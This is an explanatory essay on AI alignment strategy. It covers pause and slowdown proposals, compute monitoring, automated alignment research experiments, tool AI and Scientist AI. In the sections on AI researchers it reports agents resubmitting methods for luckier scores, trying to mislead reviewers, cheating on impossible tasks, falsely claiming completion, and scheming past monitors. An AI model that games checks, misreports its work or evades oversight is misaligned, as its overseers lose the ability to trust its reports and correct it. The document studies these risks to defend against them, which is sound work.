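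It is also unclear how far people could trust brain emulations. If the rules for how synapses change were slightly wrong, the emulation would probably still speak coherently. The memo compares the likely result to long-term drug use, in that the person would be recognisable but their learning, emotions and personality would have changed. Researchers would therefore have to verify that an emulation had the human values it was supposed to have "by default".

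The fast versions of this route also rely on AI for most of the work, so people would still need to guard against sabotage. Greenblatt and Larsen suggest using closely controlled AI to develop systems that are not scheming, and then using those systems for the neuroscience. The AI would have less to do than in a handoff, since it would not have to decide strategy or align its own successors. People could also check parts of the work, for instance by comparing an emulated mouse's behaviour with the real animal's. An emulated scientist's judgement would be harder to check. Scanning destroys the brain, so researchers could compare the copy only with tests and records from the original person's lifetime.

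## What would slowing or pausing AI involve?

Human research and enhanced human labour both depend on capability restraint to give them enough time. Carlsmith thinks restraint matters even if AI does most of the alignment research, because the AI also needs time to finish each stage before someone builds the next generation.

### Five things people call a pause

| Arrangement | Who must act | What they restrict | How others check | How it ends |
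|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spending a lead | The company in front | Its own next models | No one has to | A rival catches up |
| Dropping out | Any one company | Its own work on the most capable models | No one has to | The company rejoins the race, or someone else finishes it |
| National regulation | One government | Risky development inside its borders | A regulator reviews each company's evidence | The regulator approves each step, or lawmakers repeal the law |
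| International slowdown | The US and China, then most other countries | Large training runs, and perhaps research | Chip tracking, inspections and spying | Governments lift the limits in stages, or the deal collapses |
| Indefinite ban | The same governments | All work towards superintelligence | The same methods, for as long as the ban lasts | It has no planned end |

A company can use its lead to slow down, or drop out of the race, without anyone else's agreement, but its rivals carry on. A six-month lead gives it at most six months of extra time, and if every company races to build a lead, none of them may have much of one. A company that drops out can put more of its resources into safety research and share the results, but the companies still racing remain dangerous. Some people would drop out anyway, because they think it is unacceptable to destroy humanity even if someone else is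 going to.

National regulation can bind every company in a country. Carlsmith would require a company planning a risky next step to send a neutral regulator a safety case, a detailed argument that the step is safe. Going ahead without approval would be illegal. Governments already ask for something similar before an airliner flies or a nuclear power station opens. Companies could still compete and keep their trade secrets. Carlsmith is comparatively optimistic that a determined government could make such a law work in its own country.

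Other countries are the harder problem, because they could catch up during a pause. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, estimate that if the US paused alone, the nearest Chinese company might catch up in about six months. If the US and China both paused but did nothing to restrain other countries, the next country might catch up in a couple of years. In an interview with Rodriguez and Cox (2026) for the 80,000 Hours Podcast, Kokotajlo is more hopeful about the US acting alone, because Chinese progress largely builds on American progress and slowing the US would slow China too. Kokotajlo now thinks the US should regulate first and then invite China to match it. Both views could be right, since a Chinese company might catch up quickly and then slow down once it had no one to follow.

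No world government exists to enforce a slowdown, so countries would have to agree to one or impose it on each other. Carlsmith expects a mixture of the two, in which some countries agree under pressure from sanctions or export controls. Agreement may be easier than in an ordinary arms race, because a country that fears its own AI as well as its rival's has a reason to hold back as long as the rival does.

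An indefinite ban is simpler in one way, because no one has to judge when AI is safe enough to continue. But it has to survive every change of government in every important country, and Carlsmith doubts that restrictions would last for decades.

### The MIRI agreement

Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) describe in detail how an international halt could work. The US and China would lead a coalition and run it through an executive council. They would attract other countries with security and access to AI infrastructure, and use sanctions if that failed. People could keep using existing AI, but no one could train more capable general-purpose systems.

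The main rule limits how much computing a developer can use to train a model. It counts this in FLOP, the individual arithmetic operations that chips perform:

- Above 10²⁴ FLOP, the coalition bans training.
- Between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP, developers need approval and inspectors monitor the training.
- Below 10²² FLOP, developers need no approval.

These limits are strict. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from January 2025, took about four times as much computing to train as the upper limit allows. Scher and colleagues set the limits low because no one knows how much computing it takes to produce a dangerous system.

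To enforce the rule, inspectors have to find the chips. Advanced AI chips are expensive and come from only a few factories, so governments can track new ones from the start. To find chips already sold, the coalition would combine supply-chain records, mandatory reporting, data on electricity use, inspections, whistleblowers and spying. Anyone with more computing power than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to keep it in a monitored facility. Inspectors there would check whether the chips were running existing models or training new ones. They would probably need continuous physical access until engineers could build tamper-resistant monitors into the chips.

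If each chip performs 400 trillion useful operations a second, a cluster at the 16-chip limit would take about 18 days to reach 10²² FLOP and about five years to reach 10²⁴. Someone with a small hidden cluster could therefore train a model that requires approval without getting it, but would struggle to train one at the upper limit.

Better algorithms would soon shrink this safety margin. Scher and colleagues cite a historical trend: the computing needed for a given level of capability falls to a third each year. If that continued, three years from now 16 chips could do what takes 432 today. The coalition would have to lower the limit to a single chip after about two and a half years to keep it equally strict. Algorithms can also improve suddenly. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the computing needed by a factor of about seven.

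The agreement would therefore also ban research that leads towards superintelligence or makes the rules harder to verify. Developers could still build specialised systems such as self-driving cars. Scher and colleagues think that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to do the banned research, so governments could track them through interviews, whistleblower programmes and spying. Inspectors would also check that developers used only approved methods in medium-sized training runs, since an unfamiliar method would suggest someone had been doing secret research.

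If a country broke the rules openly, the others would start with diplomacy and sanctions and could then use other means to disrupt its project. Carlsmith thinks the threat of cyberattacks or military strikes may be needed to make such an agreement credible. Enforcing a pause could therefore start a war, for example if a great power's data centre were attacked.

Scher and colleagues propose lifting the restrictions when certain conditions are met, rather than on a set date. The conditions might include an alignment field with years of demonstrated success, a consensus that its methods would work on superintelligence, and a single AI project under global monitoring. Meeting them could take decades. They think a five-year pause might reduce the risk substantially but might not be enough.

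Scher and colleagues want their proposal to take effect before anyone has trained AI that can substantially automate AI research, because after that governments would have to control how people run existing models as well as how they train new ones. By August 2026, AI was already leading about a quarter of Anthropic's research and development. An agreement that began now would probably need some of the more intrusive controls that Scher and colleagues hoped to avoid.

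### AI 2040: Plan A

The AI Futures Project published "AI 2040: Plan A" in July 2026. It's a year-by-year story in which the US makes good decisions while other countries behave as they realistically might. The blogger Scott Alexander, who wrote some of the text, explains the reasoning in *Introducing Plan A* (2026), and an unofficial digest, *a short summary of ai 2040 plan a*, quotes other parts. The plan has five main steps:

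1. The US and China declare their AI chips, and the whole world temporarily stops training new models.
2. Both countries move their chips into licensed data centres, where each side's auditors can inspect what the other is doing.
3. In the early 2030s, companies resume training below a ceiling on capability, which the two countries raise together.
4. In the mid-2030s, the countries hold the ceiling at about the level of top human experts and use huge numbers of these AIs for alignment research.
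5. Around 2040, once they are confident that the AIs are aligned, they hand over some of the most important powers of government. The AIs then develop superintelligence.

The AI Futures Project estimates that the two governments could find 98.5% of existing chips, because most are in enormous data centres and they could trace many of the others through sales records. The monitoring technology would take another year or two to develop. According to Rodriguez and Cox, the first equipment would cost less than $10 billion, and monitoring would add perhaps 0.1% to 1% to the cost of each new data centre.

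Under Plan A, governments would make companies publish their algorithms and training methods, whereas the MIRI agreement would ban most research. Companies would keep their models' weights private, since criminals or a secret AI project could use them. Kokotajlo argues that publishing this research would improve safety research, expose unsafe practices, and let the public see what values a company was putting into its AI. It would also let other companies and countries catch up, which Kokotajlo wants so that a few people don't control all the most powerful AI.

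Plan A still involves handing over to AI. During the 2030s, AIs do most of the alignment research, but people keep them in secure data centres, other AIs watch them, and anything suspicious goes to human monitors. In the later handoff, elected and party leaders still make everyday policy, but aligned AIs get the final say over matters such as nuclear weapons. In Alexander's example, they would refuse to launch if someone staged a coup and ordered a strike. The AIs also decide when it is safe to build superintelligence, even if that means waiting until 2100.

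The handoff could come later than 2040, because Plan A allows the pause to continue indefinitely if alignment remains unsolved. The AI Futures Project puts the chance that anything like Plan A happens at 5% to 20%. Even if it did happen, Kokotajlo thinks the chance of total catastrophe would still be roughly 15%.

The project also considered a complete shutdown, which it calls Plan S. It thinks a shutdown would be better if the agreement were likely to last and more capable AI wouldn't help much with safety. It prefers Plan A because it expects a shutdown to collapse within about a decade. The START treaties between the US and Russia lasted about thirty years, and Alexander says the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran barely lasted two.

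*AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, a blog post, argues that the plan is only half a deal, because it explains how governments would see each other's computing but not how they would make decisions. This gap is serious because each time the ceiling was due to rise, two governments could look at the same evidence and disagree about whether the next AI would be safe.

### Could a country cheat?

Secret violations are one of Carlsmith's main worries. The Soviet Union ran a huge biological weapons programme for years after signing the treaty that banned it. A data centre is easier to spot than a laboratory because of its size and electricity use, but research on algorithms needs less equipment and is much harder to detect.

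Carlsmith uses an estimate that better algorithms halve the computing needed for a given level of capability every eight months. At that rate, a secret project with a fraction *f* of the leader's computing could match the level at which the leader paused after

8 months × log₂(1 / *f*)

A project with 10% of the leader's computing would take a little over two years, and one with 1% would take about four and a half. If China hid 1.5% of its chips, and these amounted to 1.5% of the leader's computing, it would need about four years. The halving time is uncertain, with a 95% range of five to fourteen months, so China could need between two and a half and seven years.

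The AI Futures Project is more optimistic and calculates that a country hiding 1.5% of its computing would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage. The two figures measure different things, and matching the level at which a rival paused is easier than reaching superintelligence. A pause would also slow research on algorithms, because the experiments need computing, but a secret project under Plan A could read everyone else's published research.

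Carlsmith responds to the worry about cheating by arguing that a pause doesn't have to last for decades to be useful. A large coalition that monitored chips could be reasonably confident that no one would build world-threatening AI for at least a few years, and it could tighten its limits as algorithms improved. Carlsmith expects those first years to be the most valuable for alignment research. To be sure of stopping secret research for much longer, governments might need a level of surveillance that Carlsmith finds frightening in itself.

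The unofficial summary of Plan A also replies that companies already develop powerful AI largely in secret. A pause with some cheating could still be safer than an open race. But the cheaters would probably be the people least worried about safety, so even a small secret project could be unusually dangerous.

### Would a pause give someone too much power?

Carlsmith's most prominent worry about a pause doing harm is that it could concentrate power. This is less of a problem within one country, where the regulator doesn't have to own any AI. The US Federal Aviation Administration, for example, approves aircraft without building them, and several manufacturers still compete.

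It is much harder to find a neutral regulator for rival countries. Suppose the US asked an international body to approve its next model. The inspectors would need to see how the model worked, and American officials would assume that anything a Chinese inspector saw would reach Beijing. The countries could solve this by merging their projects, or one could become strong enough to impose its rules on the others. Either way, a few people might end up controlling the only advanced AI.

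Supporters of a pause reply that the current race could concentrate power even more. Scher and colleagues think between one and ten people might control an aligned superintelligence if a private company built it. Carlsmith suggests dividing oversight among several independent bodies, requiring transparency, and giving the rules an expiry date. Under Plan A, each country regulates its own companies and checks what the others are doing, with no global regulator. A commenter on the AI Futures Project's announcement doubted that this arrangement would last, because a government that really believed in superintelligence would probably take over the companies.

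A related objection is that democracies could lose ground to authoritarian states. A democracy might regulate its companies while a dictatorship did not, or its rivals might catch up during the pause. In principle, an agreement could freeze every country in its current position. But a freeze gets harder to maintain once countries start approving new models, because the leading countries may have to share the secrets behind their lead.

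Both detailed proposals would end the US lead in AI. Scher and colleagues list this as a drawback, while letting others catch up is one of Kokotajlo's aims. Alexander thinks China might agree for this reason, since it is behind and would gain from an enforced tie. Whether giving up the lead is worthwhile depends partly on how bad permanent authoritarian rule would be compared with losing control to AI. Carlsmith declines to rank the two but thinks people who worry about AI safety have often been too quick to dismiss the first.

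### What happens when the limits lift?

A pause can make the next race faster. If chip factories keep running while training is on hold, developers will have far more computing power when it resumes. Researchers often call this build-up an "overhang". Kokotajlo thinks that if a deal collapsed, developers might have 10 or even 100 times as much computing power as they would have had without the deal. AI could then improve too quickly for people to study each generation or for society to adapt.

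If governments end a pause deliberately, they can avoid a sudden jump by lifting the limits in stages. Carlsmith thinks of restraint this way, with a new safety standard at each level of capability, rather than as one long stop followed by a return to the race.

This doesn't help if the agreement collapses, so Plan A proposes putting the new data centres where they wouldn't outlast it. China would build its new ones in Canada and the US would build its own in Mongolia, where the other side could easily seize them. If the agreement ended, each country would destroy its own chips rather than let its rival have them. The plan calls this Mutually Assured Compute Destruction.

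It might not work, because governments would have to destroy some of the most valuable equipment in the world in the middle of a crisis, and either side might delay or try to move its chips first. Larsen, who helped write the plan, accepts that building more data centres makes sense only if this threat is reliable, the monitoring works, and developing AI quickly brings large benefits. Otherwise, the extra computing power could make a failed pause more dangerous than no pause.

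Scher and colleagues would stop new training but leave existing chips in use, and they acknowledge that a country could therefore break out of the agreement fairly quickly. If governments instead dismantled the chips and the factories that make them, rebuilding might take a decade or more. Dismantling would be the safest arrangement if the agreement collapsed, but countries would be harder to persuade because people would lose many of the benefits they already get from AI.

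### What is the extra time for?

People who support a pause disagree about who should do the alignment research during it. Carlsmith mainly favors using AI, under restrictions that keep it safe, because people working without AI might need a longer pause than governments could maintain. Plan A takes a similar approach. Kokotajlo thinks that even a decade probably wouldn't be enough for people without AI, but that a billion aligned AI researchers, each thinking 100 times as fast as a person, might plausibly solve the problem in a few years.

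Scher and colleagues consider handing alignment research over to AI an irresponsible gamble. Early human-level AIs might not be able to solve alignment quickly, and more capable ones would be more dangerous to build. The AIs would also have to be aligned already or do useful work despite being misaligned, and Scher and colleagues think neither is likely. They would rather wait for a mature research field with a long record of success. Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), would use the time to develop enhanced human researchers instead.

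Others would instead have governments use the time to prepare for unemployment, strengthen the agreement, or improve how they make decisions, and then ask whether anyone should build superintelligence at all. Carlsmith thinks that giving up superintelligence forever would be a serious mistake, and that restrictions would be too leaky to achieve this anyway.

What the agreement has to allow depends on whether AI helps with the research. AI-assisted research needs capable models and a lot of computing, and both would be dangerous if the agreement collapsed or the models escaped. Human research needs neither, so governments could set much stricter limits, but they would have to keep them in place for longer. The human option is therefore more attractive to someone who expects international agreements to last, while someone who expects them to collapse within ten years has a reason to accept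 AI help, provided that people can contain the AI.

In either case, each year of delay also adds background risk, and advanced AI might have saved some of the people who die in the meantime. Carlsmith still thinks a pause of at least a few years would be worthwhile if governments could carry it out well.

### The politics in December 2026

In September 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar proposed a permanent US ban on superintelligence. According to their summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* would also pause advanced AI development until a new federal agency had set safety rules. People who broke the law could spend up to 20 years in prison, and companies could face a "corporate death penalty". The bill would commit the US to seeking international agreements against superintelligence.

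The bill defines superintelligence very broadly, including both AI that matches human abilities across a wide range of tasks and AI that could plan and carry out the overthrow of the US government. Developers therefore couldn't build an alignment MVP or the expert-level researchers in Plan A. Congress would in effect be choosing to rely on human research, perhaps with help from weaker AI, and would have to keep the ban in place until that research was done.

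The bill has not become law. *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (Cappelletti, 2026) reported that it faced long odds in a Republican-controlled Congress that had struggled to agree even on milder rules. President Trump has resisted calls for more oversight, including from the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI. Several employees of leading AI companies support the bill, among them a safety researcher at OpenAI and an engineer at Google DeepMind. In November, the magazine Reason reported that Casar's priority for the next Congress was a narrower ban on AI that builds better AI. Such a ban would directly target the feedback loop that makes human researchers fall behind.

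On 30 November, British Prime Minister Andy Burnham said that AI could advance faster than people's ability to control it, and called for an international agreement in 2027, when Britain will lead the G20 group of major economies. According to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026), Britain's AI Security Institute has found no reliable proof that current safety methods will work on more powerful systems. Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026) reports that the government wants this agreement before it introduces its own AI law.

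The proposed deal, called the Manchester Compact, would cover human intervention, incident reporting and independent safety checks, according to EconoTimes' *UK PM Burnham Puts Human Control of AI at Center* (2026). None of these measures would in itself limit how capable AI becomes, so the compact would not be a pause, but it could help prepare for one. The US and China both belong to the G20, and Scher and colleagues recommend starting with transparency and confidence-building measures, as countries have often done in arms control.

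Any larger agreement would also need technology that lets countries check each other's data centres. IFP, an American think tank, wants the US government's AI standards centre, CAISI, to lead a consortium with industry to build and test this technology. Governments could start this work before agreeing on any limits. If the AI Futures Project's estimate is right, starting early would save a year or two once they reached an agreement.

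## Can AI help without being deferred to?

A slowdown leaves open how much AI should help with alignment research in the meantime. Under Plan A, AIs do most of the research, and even the MIRI agreement would let people keep using existing models. Narrow assistance lets people accept this help without a handoff, because they still set the direction and check the results. How useful it is depends on how much of the research they can check.

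### Three ways to check research

Carlsmith divides research into three kinds according to how people judge whether it is any good.

"Number go up" research, as Carlsmith calls it, is the easiest kind to judge because a clear measurement either improves or doesn't. Work on making AI more capable benefits a lot from such measurements, and some alignment work has them too. Researchers can count how often a model tells users what they want to hear (sycophancy), cheats to get a better score (reward hacking), or gives a false account of its own reasoning, and then train it to do these things less.

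In normal science, people also have to judge whether an experiment was well designed and what its results mean. They are fairly good at this, because they can test a hypothesis against new data and check the mathematics. Carlsmith puts much of today's alignment research in this category. For example, one team found that training a model to write insecure code made it misaligned in other ways. Another tested whether auditors could find a language model's hidden goals. Alignment researchers have an advantage over biologists, since they can look inside a model and run experiments as fast as their computers allow.

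Conceptual research is work that people have to judge by thinking and arguing, because no experiment or proof can settle it in time. Philosophy and forecasting the distant future are typical examples. In alignment, it includes working out how a model might come to scheme, proposing ways to supervise AI that doesn't exist yet, choosing an overall strategy, and writing safety cases. The category depends on how people check the work, not how original it is. Einstein's theory of relativity was a great conceptual breakthrough, but Carlsmith doesn't count it as conceptual research because physicists could test its predictions. Work can also move out of the category, as some ideas about deceptive AI did when researchers became able to test them.

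People have a much weaker record of judging conceptual research than research they can test, and experts often never agree about it, so this is where AI help is hardest to check. Carlsmith is cautiously optimistic that people could build an alignment MVP mainly through research they can test. AI could do a great deal of that research, including some on how to check conceptual work. For example, researchers could plant subtle mistakes in philosophical arguments and see whether AI helps people find them. But a safety case for the MVP would still be partly conceptual, because someone has to combine many kinds of evidence into one estimate of risk.

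### An experiment with AI researchers

In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) tested AI on the kind of alignment research that is easiest to check. They chose ten known failures, including deception, sycophancy, reward hacking and giving in to jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's safety training). They had agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 try to train these failures out of small open models.

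For each failure, four agents surveyed the published research, and five others then worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each of the five repeatedly proposed a training method and wrote it up as a short paper. Once an AI monitor had approved the code, the agent trained the model for about half an hour on one GPU, and a separate program scored the result on three to five benchmarks. The agents could build on each other's methods. They knew which benchmarks would be used for scoring but never saw the test questions. The researchers also kept one benchmark secret to see whether any improvement carried over to it.

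The score on each benchmark was the share of the possible improvement that a method achieved:

(score after training − original score) / (perfect score − original score)

A model that went from 60% to 80% would score one half. Chen and colleagues combined the benchmarks using a geometric mean, so a method scored zero overall if it left any one benchmark unimproved. They also rejected methods that clearly damaged the model's general abilities.

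For all ten failures, the agents' top method beat the original model on the secret benchmark. The methods chosen for further testing also worked on models up to 4.7 times as large. For seven of the failures, Chen and colleagues had collected 30 ideas from 28 researchers with experience in AI safety. The agents overtook the best human idea after 6.4 hours on average. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison was uneven. The human researchers had up to eight hours to develop an idea but couldn't revise it after seeing results, while the agents' score was the best of roughly 150 attempts. Giving the agents a human idea to start from didn't improve their results.

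A smaller test came closer to a handoff, where AI aligns its successors. Claude Sonnet 5 produced training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model. After about 60 hours and more than 50 attempts, the best result scored 65% on an automated alignment audit. The version Anthropic released, after its full alignment training, scored 72%. But the test doesn't show that Sonnet 5 could align a successor in general, because the early version had already received some alignment training and the audit covered only the ten chosen failures.

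People controlled these experiments by deciding what to fix, how to measure it and what counted as cheating. Those decisions mattered, as when the agents worked towards a single benchmark and the improvement didn't generalise. Within these limits, the agents needed little direction.

AI also did much of the checking. AI monitors approved the code, and AI graded many of the answers and looked for cheating afterwards. It found cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, or 2.4%. In 26 of these, the agent had resubmitted an unchanged method, hoping for a luckier score. In eight, it had tried to mislead the reviewer. The count excludes any cheating that the monitors missed. People could still rerun a method they doubted, but they did not do so for most of the work.

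This approach also works only if someone has already noticed and measured the failure. Chen and colleagues point out that a new or rare failure has no benchmark, so the agents would have nothing to improve.

### How much could limited help speed things up?

AI doesn't have to match the best researchers to be useful. A commenter on Clymer's (2025) post *Training AI to do alignment research we don’t already know how to do* distinguishes using AI to speed up alignment research from deferring to it, which requires AI that is fully competitive with people. The commenter guesses that AI able to do week-long machine-learning tasks, but with no interesting ideas of its own, could make safety work five to ten times as fast if it were cheap and quick enough.

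By Amdahl's law, this would require such tasks to make up most of the work. Even if AI did them instantly, they would have to be 80% of the work for a fivefold speedup and 90% for a tenfold one. Another commenter doubts that they make up that much, arguing that "real alignment" requires a person to gain a deep understanding of intelligence and agency. The first commenter thinks ordinary machine-learning research can improve the odds without that understanding. If the second commenter is right, people who rely on narrow assistance will still need a lot of time for the rest of the work.

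### How small judgements add up

Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues at Britain's AI Security Institute argue in *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (2026) that even tasks that look easy to check contain judgements that people will miss. Their paper is an argument rather than an experiment. It explains how research done by AIs that are not scheming could still convince people that a dangerous model was safe.

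According to Bowkis and colleagues, the purpose of the research is to estimate the probability that the next model is not scheming. Researchers can't safely find out by giving the model a chance to do serious harm, so they have to use substitutes, such as honesty tests and experiments on weaker models, and then judge how much these reveal about the model itself. There is no clear standard for getting this right, and Bowkis and colleagues think people's judgement about it is systematically flawed.

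Agents also make smaller judgements earlier in the research. For example, an agent doing automated red teaming, which means trying to provoke a model into misbehaving, has to decide which behaviours to look for, how to set up each scenario, how to interpret an unclear response, and what to put in its report. This makes the work harder to check than it looks, because confirming that the code works and the totals are correct doesn't check any of those decisions.

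People may also miss mistakes that they wouldn't make themselves. For example, an agent might name a file "scheming_test.py" and so reveal the test to the model being tested. A human researcher would be unlikely to do this, so a reviewer might not think to check for it. Training can make the problem worse. If developers reward AI for research that reviewers approve of, the remaining mistakes will tend to be ones reviewers don't notice.

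Even correct studies can add up to a wrong conclusion. Bowkis and colleagues imagine ten papers that each provide evidence that the next model isn't scheming, but that all rely on the same theory of how AI agents behave. A calculation with invented figures shows how much this could matter:

- Before reading the papers, people think there is a 20% chance that the model is scheming.
- If the theory is right, each study has a 90% chance of a reassuring result when the model is safe and a 30% chance when it is scheming.
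- All ten results are reassuring.

If the studies are independent, each one divides the odds of scheming by three, and together they lower the odds from 1 in 4 to about 1 in 236,000. But suppose there is a 10% chance that the shared theory is wrong, and that the studies would then look reassuring whether or not the model was scheming. The chance of scheming is then 5.7%, more than 10,000 times as high. More papers based on the same theory would not lower it.

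Human researchers also share mistaken assumptions. Nineteenth-century physicists widely believed that light travelled through an invisible aether, until experiments and a better theory persuaded them otherwise. Alignment researchers might not get the same chance to correct themselves, because they could discover their mistake only after releasing a dangerous model. Bowkis and colleagues also expect shared mistakes to be a worse problem among copies of one AI, which have more blind spots in common.

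They don't estimate how often any of this would lead to a wrong decision, and the evidence they cite from current models is indirect. When developers gave models impossible coding tasks, Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat 45% of the time and GPT-5.5 falsely said it had finished 29% of the time. These tasks encourage cheating, so the rates on ordinary research are probably lower, as the 2.4% in Chen and colleagues' experiment suggests. But that experiment had clear benchmarks, which a safety case lacks.

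The two papers are compatible. Chen and colleagues chose benchmarked tasks partly because Bowkis and colleagues had warned about tasks without benchmarks. Together, the papers suggest that people can delegate to AI a lot of work on known failures, but that having a person write the final safety assessment is not enough if AI has made most of the judgements behind it.

### From hypothesis to release

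Suppose a company wants to find out whether a new training method would make its next model less deceptive. AI helps throughout, and people have to trust it in a different way at each step:

1. **Choosing a method.** An agent reads several hundred papers and recommends three methods. People can assess those three, but they trust the agent not to have left out a better one. In Chen and colleagues' experiment, 98% of the methods for reducing sycophancy used the same basic approach.
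2. **Designing the test.** The agent writes scenarios in which a model might lie. People can read some of them, but they trust that the full set covers the kinds of deception that matter and doesn't reveal that it is a test.
3. **Running the experiment.** People can read the code and repeat the run, so this step is the easiest to check. They start to rely on trust when there is too much of it. At two hours each, reading the code for 1,601 methods would take one person more than a year and a half of full-time work.
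4. **Grading the results.** Another AI grades 10,000 conversations, and people regrade 300 chosen at random. They would notice if the grader were often wrong. But if it had missed five serious lies, there would be only about a one-in-seven chance that their sample included any of them.
5. **Applying the results to the next model.** The method worked on existing models, and someone has to judge whether it will work on a more capable one. People may get this wrong, but they are deferring only if they accept the agent's judgement because they can't assess it.
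6. **Writing the safety case.** An agent combines this project with hundreds of others. People can follow the argument, but they trust the agent to have noticed which studies share a weakness.
7. **Deciding on release.** Executives read the safety case and approve the model. They could still refuse, but if they relied on AI at every earlier step, they have no independent reason to.

In the first four steps, people can take back control by spending more time or testing fewer methods. The company could also bring in a second team to design its own scenarios. More time may not help with the fifth and sixth steps, because people may not know how to do them well even without AI. A company that leaves them to AI is deferring on the question that matters most, even if people have carefully checked the code. This is especially dangerous at companies where people already review very little of what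 agents do.

### Tool AI

Some researchers want to design AI that permanently remains an assistant. The physicist Anthony Aguirre proposes "tool AI", which never combines high levels of autonomy, generality and intelligence. In *Engineering the future*, a chapter of his 2025 essay *Keep The Future Human*, Aguirre writes that developers could still build systems with high levels of any two of these, though they would have to manage them carefully. For example, they could build a very capable system for one scientific task, or one that answers questions on any subject but doesn't act on its own.

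People would stay closely involved and make the important decisions. If a system could do some things by itself, its developers would have to state the probability of a dangerous failure and justify that figure. Aguirre hopes developers could eventually prove mathematically that a system had certain properties, for example that a person could always shut it down. When Aguirre wrote, such proofs were possible only for short programs and simple properties.

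In *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, Carlsmith likes the idea of steering AI towards safer designs but expects people to lose more by it than Aguirre hopes. He doubts that tool AI could be a permanent solution, for much the same reasons he doubts an indefinite ban could be, and sees it as a stage that needs a further step after it.

Aguirre argues that people "may lose surprisingly little" by waiting to build more powerful AI. They have barely begun to use the AI they already have, and some of the most useful scientific systems are narrow. AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, took about one hundred-thousandth of the computing used to train GPT-4. Aguirre accepts that finding cures for diseases would take longer, and considers this a real loss. But people could still build more powerful AI once they know how to do it safely, whereas a catastrophe might be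 permanent.

This is a strong argument for waiting, but a weaker guide to how people would learn to build powerful AI safely in the meantime. They would need either to solve alignment with tools or to accept never building powerful AI. Writing in 2025, Aguirre also concedes that it may be hard to build a very general and capable system that no one can easily make autonomous, and that tools are "probably" manageable while they remain comparable to the best systems of that time. Agents have become much more autonomous since then, so companies would probably have to give up some of the AI they already use.

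### Scientist AI

The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio wants to build AI that understands the world but has no goals in it. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) calls this "Scientist AI". Developers train today's models to imitate what people write and then to produce answers people like, which Bengio thinks gives the models goals no one chose. A Scientist AI would instead estimate how likely a statement is to be true.

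Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, describe how this would work:

1. Software labels the training data, separating what people have said from what is known. Most text becomes a record that someone made a claim. Only things like measurements, proofs and the results of calculations count as facts.
2. Developers train a predictor to explain the data and assign probabilities to statements. If many people write that the Earth is flat, it should conclude that they hold a false belief. Training never rewards the predictor for what happens after it gives an answer, so it should have no reason to influence events.
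3. Before the system gives an answer or another AI takes an action, the predictor estimates the chance of particular harms. Ordinary software blocks anything too risky.

Bengio and colleagues prove that, under certain assumptions, training is very unlikely to produce a predictor that remains dangerous despite these safeguards. Such a predictor would have to underestimate harm in a coordinated way across many questions. Very few possible predictors would do that by chance, and training doesn't favour those few.

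*An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026), an announcement from LawZero, the nonprofit Bengio leads, calls the result a fundamental shift in the development of safe AI. But the result depends heavily on its assumptions. The paper sets out requirements for the labelling step, not a finished method. The proof also doesn't cover mistakes caused by too little data or computing, or people using the system to do harm.

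People could also defer to a Scientist AI. If they asked it whether their next model was safe and couldn't check the answer, they would be relying on it just as they would on an AI researcher. They would have better grounds for trusting it not to lie, and it could list the statements behind its estimate for them to examine. In principle it might also be better at combining evidence from studies that share a weakness, since it is meant to consider how statements relate to one another. But it could still be wrong, and they might not be able to tell.

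A common objection to Scientist AI is that it only makes predictions, while companies want agents that can do things. In an April 2026 interview with the podcast host Rob Wiblin, Bengio answered that companies could begin by using the predictor to block dangerous actions by their existing agents. He said they could later turn it into an agent by asking it which actions would achieve a goal safely. Bengio thinks such an agent might be more capable than today's, because a system that understands causes should cope better with unfamiliar situations.

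If this worked, it would answer Carlsmith's worry about lost benefits, but people would no longer be limiting AI to narrow assistance. The published proof covers the predictor, but Bengio has not yet shown that an agent built from it would be equally safe. The 2025 proposal also lists helping to build superintelligence more safely among Scientist AI's three main uses. Scientist AI is therefore better understood as a safer way to build powerful AI than as a way to do without it.

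It might also arrive too late. LawZero had raised about $35 million by April, and a version that could compete with the leading models would cost billions. Bengio replies that the stakes are too high not to try. In the meantime, he asks companies not to let AI they can't trust design the next generation, which the leading companies are trying to do.

### How long could people stay in charge?

People can keep AI in an assisting role only while it remains at a level they can supervise. In Carlsmith's example, a detective believes a detailed, consistent alibi partly because the suspect probably couldn't have invented it. The same story from a superintelligence would prove very little. Similarly, a convincing safety case is weaker evidence when it comes from an AI that could make a false one equally convincing.

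How capable an AI people can supervise depends on the task. They may be able to supervise very capable AI when it works towards a good benchmark, while a safety case could already be close to the limit of what they can check. A company could therefore give AI the testable work and reserve the rest for people. But it would also have to be able to contain the AI if it turned out to be hostile. Otherwise, the AI would be too dangerous to use even on simple tasks.

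Better methods of supervision could help people check more difficult work. For example, two AIs could debate a claim in front of a human judge, or break a difficult question into parts that people can check. Carlsmith is unsure how much such methods would help, and doubts that a crowd of untrained workers could use them to judge new research in string theory. Bowkis and colleagues add that existing methods have no good way to combine pieces of evidence that might share a flaw. If people rely on AI to do the checking, they also have to be able to check that AI.

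If AI keeps improving faster than supervision does, narrow assistance will turn into the unplanned handoff that Greenblatt and Larsen predict. To prevent this, companies or governments would have to limit capabilities through one of the forms of restraint already described, and raise them only as people showed they could supervise the next level. Companies would also have to let human review set the pace. Anyone who uses narrow assistance as the baseline assumes that both would happen and last until people had finished the research or decided to hand it over.

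## What changes if the handoff is only delayed?

Someone who says "not yet" accepts that AI will eventually take over alignment research and disagrees only about when. Unlike someone who says "never", they only need a reason to think the handoff will be safer later.

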